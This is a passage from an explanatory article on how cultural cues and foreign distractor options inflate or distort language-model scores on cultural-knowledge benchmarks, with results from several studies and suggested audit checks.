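| GPT-4o | 88.5 | 91.6 | 82.3 | 21.9 | 37.5 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.1 | 81.0 | 69.1 | 12.8 | 15.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 77.7 | 82.9 | 64.0 | 16.9 | 23.6 | 10.9 |
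| Qwen2 VL 72B | 74.2 | 80.8 | 62.4 | 12.7 | 21.3 | 8.4 |
| NVLM-D 72B | 69.8 | 78.9 | 52.1 | 4.7 | 10.3 | 2.9 |

The misleading cue lowered GPT-4o's score by about 6 points with answer options and 7 without. The relative loss was much larger without options, where the model lost about a third of its correct answers, compared with 7 percent with options. The helpful location also raised GPT-4o's score much more without options, presumably because the five options had already narrowed the possible answers.

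These models are now old, and the comparison has flaws. Winata and colleagues paired dishes with questions at random, so the three conditions may include different photographs, and some of the gaps may reflect harder dishes. They also didn't include a neutral sentence to compare with the one about the Korean restaurant. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the wrong answers were Korean dishes.

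### Flags, landmarks and faces

Newer tests do count which wrong answers models give. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *World in a Frame*, took photographs of 247 foods from 30 countries and used image editing to put each food on a plain white background, then added street scenes and landmarks from different continents. Ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had to name the food and the country most closely associated with it. The correct answers stayed the same because a dish's origin doesn't depend on where it is photographed.

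Accuracy fell by up to 14 points for the country and 8 for the name of the food, compared with the plain background. When the researchers added a background or a second dish, on average 15 percent of country answers changed to the country of the added item, and another 12 percent changed to a different country on the same continent. Backgrounds had more influence than a second dish. Gemini was more accurate than GPT-5 overall but switched to the misleading country more often, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a model resists misleading cues.

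Irawan, Hanif and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Confused Tourists*, added flags and landmarks to pictures of 243 dishes, garments and musical instruments. In the simpler version, they pasted a small picture of the flag or landmark into a corner. A wrong flag lowered accuracy by up to 18.4 percent and a wrong landmark by up to 6.9 percent. When an image generator worked the cue into the scene, the average loss rose from 8.4 to 17.3 percent. Switching on a model's reasoning mode did not help significantly.

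The flag result needs some caution because a flag in the corner of a food picture is often a label for the food's origin, so a model that relies on it may be following a reasonable convention. A landmark in the background is closer to an irrelevant cue.

Irawan and colleagues also report distraction likelihood, the share of wrong country answers that name the misleading country. It tended to be higher in regions where a model was less accurate, with a correlation of −0.76. Because it is calculated only from wrong answers, a model with a higher distraction likelihood can still give the misleading answer less often. For example, a model that is wrong 10 percent of the time, with a distraction likelihood of 60 percent, gives the misleading answer to 6 questions in 100, while one that is wrong 50 percent of the time, with a distraction likelihood of 30 percent, gives it to 15.

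In *When Tom Eats Kimchi*, Kim, Thu and colleagues (2025) replaced the people in photographs of food, festivals and clothing from five countries with people of other ethnicities. Models' accuracy in naming the country fell by 7.6 points on average, but by only 2.0 points when the new person resembled most of the country's population. Image editing can itself make a picture harder to recognise, but the smaller fall means that editing alone probably explains only a small part of the loss, although the pictures with the smaller fall were also edited less. The largest falls were for pictures from Myanmar and Azerbaijan, where GPT-4o lost up to 58 points.

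A written test can use the same kind of control. The auditor first replaces "Busan" with "Daegu", another South Korean city, and then with a city in another country. If accuracy falls by 3 points for Daegu and 10 for the foreign city, only about 7 points are due to the change of country.

### When a name contradicts the text

A swap can also make two cues conflict. In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) gave models a text stating that Li Wei lives in Russia and Sergey lives in China, then asked who lives in Russia. The text contains the answer, so the question requires no knowledge of either country. Mistral-7B-v0.2 replied that Li Wei does not live in Russia because the name is Chinese, and concluded that neither man lives there.

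That reply is one example from a test with 156 such questions in each of 13 languages. The researchers single out five of the 14 models, including this Mistral model and the smallest Llama 3.2, for doing poorly in several languages. All five have about 7 billion parameters or fewer, which is small by current standards, so the result is more a warning about weak models than a description of recent ones.

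The test also has no matched version, in which Li Wei lives in China and Sergey in Russia, because Aggarwal and colleagues deliberately avoided pairing names with the countries they suggest. Without that comparison, the test can't isolate the influence of the name. A model that reads short texts badly would fail both versions, while one that errs because of the names would fail only the mismatched version.

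Someone building a cultural test can use a mismatched name and country as a simple screening question. If a model rejects the premise that Li Wei lives in Russia, its answer to an item about his breakfast there is weak evidence about its knowledge of Russian food.

### Maths problems with new names and foods

Unfamiliar words can lower a model's score even when a question has nothing to do with culture. Karim and colleagues tested this by rewriting their set of school maths problems for Haiti, Moldova, Pakistan, Solomon Islands, Somalia and Suriname. They replaced names, foods, places and similar details but kept every number and operation. Lisa and Peter, who sell chocolate bars in the original, become Momna Janjua and Yusra Shah in the Pakistani version.

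Fourteen models answered each problem three times, and a problem counted as solved only if all three answers were right. Scores fell by between 0.3 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the Haitian version, and 5.9 points, for Llama 3.1-8B. The losses were statistically significant by McNemar's test on most versions for models such as Llama 3.1-70B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but generally not for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

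This is a nearly pure example of the first swap design, because the answer to a sum doesn't depend on who is selling what. A 4-point loss after a swap in a cultural test could therefore come entirely from unfamiliar wording. The auditor can estimate this effect by making the same replacements in questions that need no cultural knowledge, then subtract that loss from the loss on the cultural test.

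The cause of the lower scores on the maths problems is less certain. Karim and colleagues think it very likely that models had seen the original problems in training, so any rewording might have lowered scores, even changing Lisa and Peter to Anna and David. Uncommon names can also split into more tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. In one Moldovan example, the new names lengthened the problem from 104 tokens to 109.

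### This country or any country

In the second design, a model should give different answers for different countries. Naming the wrong country helps test whether it does. An improvement after naming the right country isn't enough evidence, because the model might respond in much the same way to any country.

#### Survey respondents with the wrong country

Wang (2026) ran this check on simulated survey answers in *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*. The models received profiles of real respondents from 30 countries in the European Social Survey, with details such as age, education and household size, and answered 42 of the survey's questions in their place. For each question, Wang correlated the 30 simulated country averages with the real ones. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means no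 relationship.

The table gives the median correlation for one model, Qwen 2.5-7B, on the 29 questions whose scales run in the same direction as the question.

| Country name in the profile | Correlation with the respondents' own countries |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.56 |
| Missing | 0.40 |
| Wrong | 0.34 |

A wrong name hurt the model's performance more than no name, which would not happen if the model ignored the name. The evidence is fairly thin, because the median difference per question was −0.096 with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.142 to −0.003, almost reaching zero.

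Wang also scored the same answers against the wrongly named country, to check whether they reflected that country's attitudes instead. The match improved by a median of only 0.012, and the interval included zero. So the wrong name made the answers match the respondents' own countries less well, without making them match the named country noticeably better.

Scoring both ways was necessary because a Finnish profile labelled "Portugal" has no single correct answer. The rest of the profile still contains information about Finland, which could also explain why the answers didn't move further towards Portugal.

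Other results suggest that the model's representation of each country was coarse. Profiles containing only the country name gave a median correlation of 0.52 across all 42 questions, and fuller profiles did not consistently raise it. Averaging the real survey results of a country's neighbours, without any language model, gave 0.55.

The answer format could reverse the effect of the country name. Thirteen questions had scales that ran against the direction of the question, and on 12 of these the correct country name made the correlation worse. When Wang retested some of the questions with the ends of the scale labelled in words, the name helped on most of them. A model may therefore contain roughly correct information about how countries differ but use the answer scale backwards.

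#### Profiles from other countries

*Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for making models reflect a country's moral preferences. The models had to choose whom a self-driving car should spare, for example the young or the old. The method prompts a model with four personas based on survey data from the country, three for age groups and one for the whole population, and combines the results.

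The researchers measured how far the model's preferences were from those of people in each of 20 countries, so a lower score is better. They then gave the model the profile of a different country, either a random one or the most distant one.

| Profile | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct country | 0.356 | 0.395 |
| Random other country | 0.357 | 0.412 |
| Most distant country | 0.359 | 0.416 |

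Without the method, the 7B model's distance was 0.449, so a random wrong profile kept about 99 percent of the improvement. The 14B model lost more with a wrong profile, about 0.02, but the confidence interval excluded zero only for the most distant country. The correct profile was better in 10 to 12 of the 20 countries, depending on the model and the replacement, which is close to the 10 expected by chance.

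Dao-Sy and colleagues added a permutation check, which keeps the model's answers but shuffles the countries used to score them. For example, the preferences produced for Brazil might be compared with those of people in Japan. They repeated this random assignment 1,000 times. If the answers were specific to each country, the true assignment should score higher than nearly all the shuffled ones. But the p-values were about 0.75 to 1.00, meaning that at least three quarters of the random assignments scored as well or better.

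Much of the improvement may have come from a change that suits every country. The distance measure is lower when choices are less extreme, and the researchers could reduce it just by making the original model less decisive. This brought the 7B model's distance to 0.359, compared with 0.362 for the full method in the same set of runs, although they used the human answers to choose how much to adjust it.

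The permutation check was applied to moral preferences rather than facts about customs, but it would also work well for a cultural test that asks the same questions about many countries, as BLEND does. The auditor scores the model's answers about Korea against the answer keys for Japan, Mexico and every other country. If the Japanese key fits almost as well as the Korean one, the score reflects either the model's general idea of East Asia or customs the two countries share. A person who knows both countries can tell which explanation is right.

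### How a swap goes wrong

The most common danger is replacing only some of the cues. If the birthday item replaces "Busan" with "Puebla" but keeps the name Min-jun, the family may well be Koreans living in Mexico, and seaweed soup remains a sensible answer. The item then fits neither design, because the new cue is relevant but doesn't determine the answer. The auditor should either replace every cue in the inventory or, for the first design, keep the original cues and add a clearly irrelevant one.

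Cues can remain in details that look like codes or data. In the European Social Survey, the code for a respondent's region begins with the country's code. Wang removed the region code when comparing profiles with and without the country name, since it would have revealed the country. Tables, people and lettering in a photograph can also reveal the country, so Kim, Park and colleagues started from a white background.

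Automatic replacement can produce implausible scenes. In the Pakistani maths problem, the two women go door to door selling boxes of *sai bhaji*, a dish of spinach and lentils. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the odd scene might cause a model to get the problem wrong even if its training data covered the food well. Someone from the culture should read each new version and judge whether the situation could happen.

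A replacement can also change the question. Karim and colleagues found that models often miscalculated when *jija* replaced "wife". In Urdu, *jija* normally means a sister's husband, so the replacement may change how the people in the problem are related. Models also sometimes treated 0.1 Haitian gourde as a whole gourde, though they handled 0.1 dollars correctly. This error has more to do with an unusual way of writing a price than with knowledge of Haiti.

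Real people cause a different problem, because a model may have learned where they lived in training. Aggarwal and colleagues gave models a prompt stating that George Washington lives in India and asked for his country of residence. Llama-3-70B's answer contradicted the prompt, stating that the first American president had lived in the United States, and the test counted this as an error. The answer is sensible for a famous person but reveals little about how the model would treat an ordinary name. An automatic search for mismatched names and countries can also produce true statements. One such statement places Daniel Ceccaldi in France, which is correct despite his name, so a model could answer "France" from its training without using the text.

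A model used as a grader can make the same mistake as the model being tested. When Aggarwal and colleagues used Llama-3-70B to mark an answer that placed Catherine the Great in India, as the text had, the grader's response still said that she had lived in Russia. Using invented people with ordinary names avoids most of this problem, and a multiple-choice format with a fixed key removes the need for a model grader.

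## Checking whether the answer options give the answer away

How much a cue helps a model depends on the answer options as well as the question. In the birthday-breakfast item, the cues gave away the answer when the wrong options were foreign, but didn't rule out any options when all four were Korean. After testing the cues in the questions, an auditor therefore needs to test the options too.

### Options from other countries

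BLEND's multiple-choice items show how a test ends up with foreign distractors. For each question about a country, Myung and colleagues collected the answers that at least two annotators in some other country had given to the same question. GPT-4 compared each candidate with all the answers from the target country. The team dropped a candidate if it meant the same as a local answer or if one was a type of the other, as an apple is a type of fruit. They then gave each item up to three of the remaining answers, each from a different country. If there were too few, GPT-4 added real things that nobody in any country would give as an answer.

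The comparison with local answers is necessary because without it an item could have two correct options. But it also removes the foreign answers that people in the target country also give, so the remaining ones are more likely to look foreign.

When asked about popular street food, four South Korean annotators named stir-fried rice cakes, five Mexicans named tacos, five Azerbaijanis named döner kebab and four Americans named hot dogs. If a question about South Korea offers these four options, a model only has to recognise which food is Korean. The country's name gives less help with the question about the most popular indoor sport, because common answers included basketball, badminton, table tennis and chess, which people play in many countries.

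BLEND also repeats the same question with different combinations of wrong options, so one question can count many times. A question with six possible wrong options has 20 combinations of three. Holidays account for 18 percent of the short-answer questions about Iran but 58 percent of the multiple-choice items. *CORAL* (2026) avoids the repetition by choosing one version of each question at random, which leaves 366 items for South Korea instead of 2,512. An auditor should do the same, or a single question with obvious options could noticeably raise the score.

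*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) used the same design for a public competition and extended BLEND to 33 combinations of language and culture. Each item's four options again represent four different countries or regions. Native speakers checked the new items and flagged any with more than one correct option, but a distractor can pass this check and still be easy to rule out.

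The organisers also tested GPT-4.1 on the new data. The table compares its percentage scores on English short-answer questions, where the model has to supply the answer itself, with its scores on multiple-choice items.

| Country or region | Short answer | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgaria | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Ecuador | 61.2 | 99.2 |
| Basque Country | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Australia | 72.0 | 90.3 |
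| Morocco | 43.4 | 84.9 |

GPT-4.1 scored highest on Australia in the short-answer format, but when it had answer options it scored higher on Bulgaria, Ecuador and the Basque Country than on Australia. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that typical Australian answers resemble those from other English-speaking countries, while Bulgarian ones stand out.

*The GaoYao Benchmark* (2026) also takes distractors from other countries. It then has a language model rewrite the items in a more complex form so that they test knowledge rather than "simple pattern matching". However, the instructions forbid changes to entities such as festivals and people's names, so a model can still rule out a distractor that names a foreign festival.

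### How elimination raises a score

In the earlier formula for a score, $k$ was the share of answers that a model knows and $g$ its success rate when it guesses the rest. If the model guesses evenly among the $m$ options that it can't rule out, $g$ is $1/m$, and the expected score is

$$
\text{score} = k + \frac{1-k}{m}
$$

A model that can answer 40 percent of the questions without guessing ($k = 0.40$) scores 0.55 on average if it guesses the rest from all four options. If the country's name lets it rule out two wrong options, it scores 0.70.

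Testers sometimes correct a score for guessing by working backwards from the formula. For four options, the estimate is

$$
\hat{k} = \frac{\text{score} - 1/4}{1 - 1/4}
$$

Correcting a score of 0.70 for guessing among four options gives 0.60. But the model was guessing between two options, for which the corrected score is 0.40, so 0.60 overstates its knowledge by half.

| Share known | Score, four options in play | Score, two options in play | Two-option score after the four-way correction |
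|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

With two options, the correction adds one third of the difference between a model's knowledge score and 100%, so it raises weak models' scores most. The first and last models in the table differ by 70 points in knowledge but by only 35 points in their two-option scores.

The formula assumes that a model either knows an answer fully or not at all, and that it always answers correctly when it knows. It also assumes that the cue removes the same number of options from every item and never the correct one. Real items break these assumptions. If a country's most popular snack is pizza, for example, a model that looks for a native dish will rule out the right answer. The model may also guess unevenly among the remaining options, since it may rate some as more likely than others.

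Even so, the formula is useful for checking whether ordinary guessing could explain a result. GPT-4.1 averaged 59.5 percent on the competition's short-answer questions and 92.7 percent on the multiple-choice items. If it knew 59.5 percent of the answers, blind guessing among four options on the rest would raise its score to only about 70 percent. To reach 92.7 percent, it would have to guess those correctly 82 percent of the time.

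Part of that difference has nothing to do with cues. The short-answer scoring matches words, so it can reject good answers. When one team had people regrade its system's Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. If GPT-4.1's true short-answer score were also 18 points higher, its guesses would still have to succeed 68 percent of the time. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it, and the multiple-choice items leave out questions without a well-defined answer. Blind guessing alone therefore doesn't explain the result, but these figures don't show how much of the rest comes from ruling out foreign options.

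Myung and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between countries' average scores on English short-answer and multiple-choice questions, and concluded that the two formats agree closely. But correlation doesn't measure this kind of inflation. If the model guesses among the same number of options for every country, the formula is linear, and the correlation between knowledge and score is 1 however much guessing adds.

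### Three checks on the options

#### Show the options without the question

The simplest check is to give a model only the four options and ask which is most likely to be correct. A score well above the 25% expected from guessing means that the options contain hints, for example because the correct one is longer or more specific. An option can also contain a scope cue, so *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (2026) uses a model to remove country names from options, along with interpretations such as "regarded as disrespectful".

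The auditor should then add the country's name but still leave out the question. Suppose a model scores 28 percent with the options alone, 61 percent with "South Korea" added and 85 percent with the full question. Adding the name raises the score by 33 points, even without the question.

#### Match each option to a country

A more direct check is to ask a model, in a separate run, which country each option comes from. A simple rule then chooses the option matched to the country in the question, or picks at random if several options match or none does. BLEND suits this check because its data record the country behind each option, as *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* shows, so the auditor can see how often the model places the options correctly.

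Chiu and colleagues ran a version of this check on CulturalBench that takes less computation. They chose the option closest in meaning to the country's name by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. This gave the right answer to 40.4 percent of the questions, compared with 25 percent by chance. Guessing at that rate is equivalent to choosing at random from about 2.5 options, and a model that knew 40 percent of the answers and guessed the rest at that rate would score 64 percent.

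CulturalBench does not systematically take its distractors from other countries, so the same method might well score higher on BLEND. A language model may also be better than an embedding at recognising where a dish comes from.

The auditor can use the matching results to split the test into items that matching solves and items it doesn't. If a model scores 92 percent on the first group and 60 percent on the second, its overall score depends heavily on the first group. The 60 percent is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, because some items in the second group have a foreign-looking correct answer, such as pizza, and the cue misleads the model. Items in that group may also be about less famous customs. It is best to report both scores.

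#### Replace the foreign options

The most informative check is to leave the question unchanged and replace the foreign distractors with ones from the culture it asks about, as in the birthday-breakfast example. A sample of 50 or 100 items is enough for a rough estimate of how far the score falls.

A lower score with local distractors does not prove that the foreign ones gave the answer away, because the local ones may be more plausible for reasons unrelated to culture. If the local distractors are absurd, the item may become easier than it was with foreign ones.

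### Ghana and the United States

In *Susu Box or Piggy Bank*, Acquaye, An and Rudinger (2024) tested models with and without the questions, in different cultural settings and with several sets of answer options. They started with 200 questions from three existing tests of common sense. Acquaye, who is Ghanaian, chose questions where Ghanaians seemed likely to disagree with the official answer.

The team made a neutral version of each question by removing cultural markers such as names and places, then inserted new markers to produce Ghanaian and American versions. Some markers were explicit, such as "in Ghana". Others were implicit. For example, a question about saving coins mentions pesewas in the Ghanaian version and pennies in the American one.

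The options came from 140 Ghanaian and 101 American volunteers, who wrote answers and rated how likely each was. For each question, the researchers generally took the answers each group rated highest and lowest. In the question about coins, the correct answers were a susu box, used for savings in Ghana, and a piggy bank. The distractors were an *asanka*, a Ghanaian grinding bowl, and a wishing well. After a final round of checks, 175 questions remained, each in three versions with the same four options.

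The table shows how often Llama3-70B, the strongest model in the study, chose each option.

| What the model saw | Ghanaian answer | American answer | Ghanaian distractor | American distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options only | 41.8% | 41.6% | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Neutral question | 23.4% | 68.6% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Ghanaian question | 60.0% | 33.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| American question | 18.0% | 77.0% | 3.0% | 2.0% |

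With only the options, the model chose the Ghanaian and American answers equally often. The researchers conclude that the wording of the American answers did not make them more attractive. When the model also saw the neutral question, it shifted strongly towards the American answer, which is further evidence of an American default.

The options-only result also suggests that the answer options contain clues. Two of the four options are correct for one country or the other, so random guessing would select one of them half the time. Llama3-70B did so 83 percent of the time without seeing a question. This may be because the two correct answers serve the same purpose. For example, a susu box and a piggy bank both hold savings, so a model can infer the question's likely topic and reject the grinding bowl. The researchers also added details from the questions to the answers to make them all seem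 relevant, which may have given the model another hint.

#### How the setting changes the choice

Changing the setting from the United States to Ghana raised the share of Ghanaian answers from 18 to 60 percent. The answer options were identical, so the setting must have caused the increase. The share rose less for weaker models, from 25 to 48 percent for Mistral-7B and from 28 to 34 percent for BERT.

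When Llama3-70B got a Ghanaian question wrong, it usually chose the American answer and seldom the incorrect Ghanaian option. A score of 60 percent alone would not show this. The model had mostly understood the question but answered it for the wrong country, which suggests that it failed to apply the cultural context, although it may also not have known the Ghanaian answer.

Two of the three prompts in the study also named the setting in the instructions. With the third, which didn't, Llama3-70B chose the Ghanaian answer to 55 percent of the Ghanaian questions. One of these questions is how Kojo can make Bronya, the Ghanaian Christmas, feel more magical for his family. The Ghanaian answer is plenty of food, drinks and games, but five of seven models chose a decorated tree, presents and lights. Gemma-7B chose correctly, but its explanation only repeated that someone with two children wanted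 to make Bronya more magical, which is little evidence of knowledge of how Ghanaians celebrate.

#### When local distractors are easier

The researchers also gave the models pairs of options. When Llama3-70B had to choose between the correct Ghanaian answer and the correct American one, it chose the one that fitted the question's setting in 67 percent of Ghanaian questions and 82 percent of American ones. When both options came from the same country as the question and only one was correct, it scored 87.7 percent for Ghana and 95.6 percent for the United States.

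This model scored higher on same-culture pairs than on mixed ones, probably because the distractors were the answers that volunteers had rated least likely. A model can rule out a grinding bowl as a place to keep coins without any information about Ghanaian savings habits. Replacing foreign options with local ones therefore removes the shortcut only if the local ones are plausible answers.

The mixed pairs also show that models don't always find the native option easily. Many answers in this study describe ordinary behaviour, such as drying herbs in the sun or in a food dehydrator, and are less clearly tied to a country than tacos are. The volunteers were mostly young. None of the models is newer than 2024, so current models may do much better at this matching.

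### Four judgments in place of one choice

Chiu and colleagues tried to make guessing harder by changing the format. The easy version of CulturalBench has 1,696 questions with four options each. The hard version turns each question into four true-or-false questions, one per option. For example, if the question is what Singaporeans use to reserve seats, a model has to judge tissues, a book and each of the other options separately. It gets credit only if all four judgments are right. Random guessing scores 6.25 percent on the hard version and 25 percent on the easy one.

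OpenAI's o1 scored highest of 29 models on the hard version, with 61.4 percent, compared with 89.6 percent on the easy one. The lowest score on the hard version was Aya-8b's 28.7 percent. Humans scored 92.4 percent on both. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current models.

Chiu and colleagues attribute much of the drop to guessing on the easy version, but stricter marking could also cause a large drop. If o1 judged each option correctly 88.5 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right on only 61 percent of questions. This is a rough calculation, because errors on the same question are probably related, but it shows that occasional mistakes on individual options could lower a score by nearly 30 points.

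The hard format also doesn't prevent a model from using the cue, because each judgment still includes the country's name. A model could answer "true" whenever an option looks native to that country and "false" otherwise. With one Korean dish and three foreign ones, this rule gets all four judgments right. The rule is harder to apply than in the easy format because the model has to decide whether each dish looks Korean enough, rather than just pick the most Korean-looking one. If the wrong options came from the same culture as the right one, the rule would fail in both formats.

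The hard version is better at showing when a model accepts only the best-known custom. For 142 questions, more than one option is correct. For example, a model asked which utensils Chinese people usually use should accept both chopsticks and a spoon. Models averaged 49.6 percent on questions with one correct answer and 20.9 percent on those with several, while people's scores differed by only 6.1 points.

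### Near and far wrong answers

In *ScopeBench*, the model reads a norm, such as not standing chopsticks upright in rice, and has to say where it belongs, with countries among the answer options. For each norm specific to one community, Liang and colleagues offered the country of origin, a distractor from the same part of the world and two distractors from other parts. The other options were that the norm is universal and "none of the above". For universal norms, the four countries all came from different parts of the world.

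In one format, the model saw all six options together and chose one. In the other, it answered yes or no for each country separately, without seeing the universal option. The researchers call it *inflation* when a model treats a community's norm as universal, and *deflation* when it treats a universal norm as belonging to a particular culture. The table shows these error rates for four of the 21 models.

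| Model | Deflation, options together | Inflation, options together | Deflation, countries separate | Inflation, countries separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.4% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 33.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.7% | 5.1% | 0.1% | 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.1% | 6.3% | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.2% | 12.9% | 0.0% | 4.4% |

Maverick makes more deflation than inflation errors when the options appear together, but more inflation errors when it judges the countries separately. This reversal occurs in 11 of the 21 models, including Maverick. The other ten, including both Claude models in the table, already make more inflation than deflation errors when the options appear together.

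Liang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the visible options. In their account, a model that sees a list of countries tends to assign a universal norm to one of them, but doesn't when it judges each country alone. This is plausible for deflation, but the two formats count different things as inflation. An inflation error means choosing "universal" when the options appear together, but saying yes to any country other than the country of origin when each country is judged separately.

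A model can link a Chinese norm to Vietnam as well as China without classifying it as universal. In the joint format, choosing Vietnam would count as a different error, *displacement*. Maverick's displacement rate in that format was 30.7 percent, close to the 33.0 percent that counted as inflation in the separate format. Much of its apparent reversal could therefore come from labeling the same error differently.

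#### Comparing one option with two

If models know roughly where a custom comes from but not the exact country, they should choose near distractors more often than far ones. Liang and colleagues tested this by subtracting the rate at which models chose the far distractors from the rate for the near one. The difference was positive for all 21 models in the separate format but for only 13 in the joint format. The researchers suggest that showing the options together disrupts the pattern.

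Each norm has one near distractor and two far ones, so a random guesser would choose a far one twice as often as the near one. GPT-5.4 chose the near distractor for 11.2 percent of norms and a far one for 11.7 percent, an average of about 5.9 percent for each far distractor. In both formats, every model chose the near distractor more often than the average far one.

Some near distractors may be partly correct. People in Japan and Korea also avoid standing chopsticks upright in rice, so a model that links this norm to Japan has made only a small mistake. Someone who knows both countries needs to check such options.

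Distractors from neighbouring cultures aren't always more tempting. *CulturalMenuBench* (2026) tests whether models can identify cuisines. If their errors were random, 18.1 percent would fall within the correct cuisine's cultural family. Across 11 model configurations, the actual share ranged from 9.8 to 22.4 percent, with no meaningful clustering above chance. An auditor should therefore measure how often models choose each distractor rather than assume that those from neighbouring cultures are harder.

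### What a change of format reveals about cues

Even when there was no cue, a model's score can fall in a new format because the model can no longer compare options, the marking is stricter, or the model has to produce an answer it could only recognise before. In the CultureLens study, models choosing between two options matched the documented norm 70 to 78 percent of the time even when nothing named the country. A fall between formats therefore shows that the original score depended on the format, but not how much of it came from the cue.

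To isolate the cue's effect, the auditor should keep the format fixed and change only the distractors. Suppose a model scores 85 percent on multiple-choice items with foreign distractors and 65 percent with equally plausible local ones. When it judges each option separately as true or false, it scores 58 percent with the foreign distractors and 39 percent with the local ones. The fall from 85 to 58 percent combines several effects of changing the format. The falls from foreign to local distractors, 20 points in multiple choice and 19 in true-or-false, are better evidence that the model was using the country's name to reject foreign options. Their similar size suggests that it did so in both formats.

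A model can't find the answer by elimination if the question has no options. *TALES* (2025), which tests knowledge of Indian cultures, favours one-word answers because they leave less room for random guessing than true-or-false or multiple-choice questions. But when there are no options, someone has to decide which answers to accept. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), people graded the models' answers for cultural accuracy and depth and for the quality of their Igbo. This gives more information than a multiple-choice letter but takes much more work.

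A model can guess from a cue even when a question has no answer options. Myung and colleagues found that GPT-4 often answered short questions about food in West Java with *seblak*, one of the region's best-known dishes, regardless of the question. These answers were wrong, but the same guess would be scored as correct on any question where *seblak* was the most popular answer.

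## Writing questions that test the knowledge itself

Someone writing a new test, unlike someone auditing an existing one, can decide how each question indicates its culture, where the wrong answers come from and whether to offer answer options at all. These choices largely determine what the score measures.

| Design | What the score mainly measures | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the place and rely on the language | Which country the model assumes | Several answers can be correct |
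| Remove the country from existing items | Whether answers agree across languages | Some cues remain, or the correct answer disappears |
| Name the country and use local wrong options | Knowledge of the custom | Wrong options are absurd, or partly right |
| Fill in the same templates for every country | The same kind of knowledge in each country | A template suits some countries badly |
| Ask for a free answer | Whether the model can produce the fact | Marking is harder, and customs that vary drop out |

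### Letting the language suggest the place

*Location Not Found* introduces LocQA, a test of 44 questions such as "What is the legal drinking age?" and "What is the national emergency phone number?" None of them names a place, so the language of the question is the only cue to which place is meant. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and answered them for 49 locales, each a country paired with a language. Spanish has 20 locales, English and French have seven each, and four languages have only one.

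The question writers had to avoid phrases like "your country", which sound odd when addressed to a model. Translators had to avoid words tied to one place, so the Hebrew version uses the general word for a parliament instead of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. Where dialects differed and no variant was more official, the translators used the one from the most populous country, which may itself be a small cue to that country.

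The researchers gave the questions to 32 models without any instructions, and another model recorded which countries' answers appeared in each response. They measured bias towards the United States, which they call global bias, as

$$
B_{US} = P_{\text{obs}}(A_{US}) - P_{\text{exp}}(A_{US})
$$

The first term is the share of responses that include the American answer. The second is the share expected to include it just because other countries sometimes have the same answer. For example, Indonesia's drinking age is listed as 21, the same as in the United States. If one of a language's two countries shares the American answer to a question, that question adds one half to the expected count.

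Across the 11 languages other than English, American answers appeared in 50 percent of responses, compared with an expected 26 percent, so the average bias was 0.24. The bias ranged from about zero for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

#### What counts as an American answer

The largest group of these responses, 17.5 percent of all responses, gave the correct local answer and added the American one. When asked in Korean for an international dialling code, for example, a model listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Japan. In 8.7 percent of responses, the model favoured an answer that was valid in some of the language's countries and matched the American one, such as 911 for a question in Spanish about emergencies, which is right for Mexico but not for Spain. Only 6.5 percent replaced the local answer entirely, as when a model answered a question in French about the signing of the constitution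 with the date for the American one.

Listing answers for several countries can raise a model's bias score, even though a list is a sensible reply to a vague question. This helps explain why global bias rose after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Tuned models listed more answers per question than their untuned versions, and the models with the largest increases also had the largest rises in global bias (a correlation of 0.95). The researchers object to how often the extra country in these lists is the United States.

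Models that evade questions get lower bias scores. The grader found no usable answer in 18.2 percent of responses, with a range of 5 to 51 percent across models. The models ranked similarly when the researchers excluded these responses.

#### Countries that share a language

A separate measure, regional bias, compares countries within a language:

$$
B_R(c) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(c)}{P_{\text{exp}}(c)}
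$$

The score is country $c$'s share of the matches between responses and correct local answers, divided by the share expected from the answer data. A country with 8 percent of the matches and an expected share of 5 percent scores 1.6. In Spanish, the models over-represented Spain, Mexico, Argentina and the United States, and under-represented Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador. Countries with more speakers generally scored higher, by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in speakers.

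#### Defaults and knowledge

A model that answers 911 when asked in Spanish for the emergency number may also know that Spain uses 112. LocQA doesn't ask about Spain, so the answer shows which country the model assumed but little about what it knows. The researchers therefore distinguish a model's propensities from its capabilities.

To test the models' capabilities, researchers repeated the questions with a prefix such as "Locale: Mexico". Among models with more than 70 percent accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of errors in which they gave the American answer (a correlation of 0.64). This share can rise even when the number of such errors falls. For example, a model that gave the American answer in six of its 30 errors would have a share of 20 percent, while a more accurate model that did so in four of its ten errors would have a share of 40 percent.

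LocQA also provides little evidence about customs. Its largest American excess, 0.30, was on questions about the state and the country. The excess was only 0.07 for "leisure and culture", but that category has just three questions, about football World Cup wins, children per family and the retirement age, and a model might make very different assumptions about customs such as birthday food.

### Local language and nearly identical options

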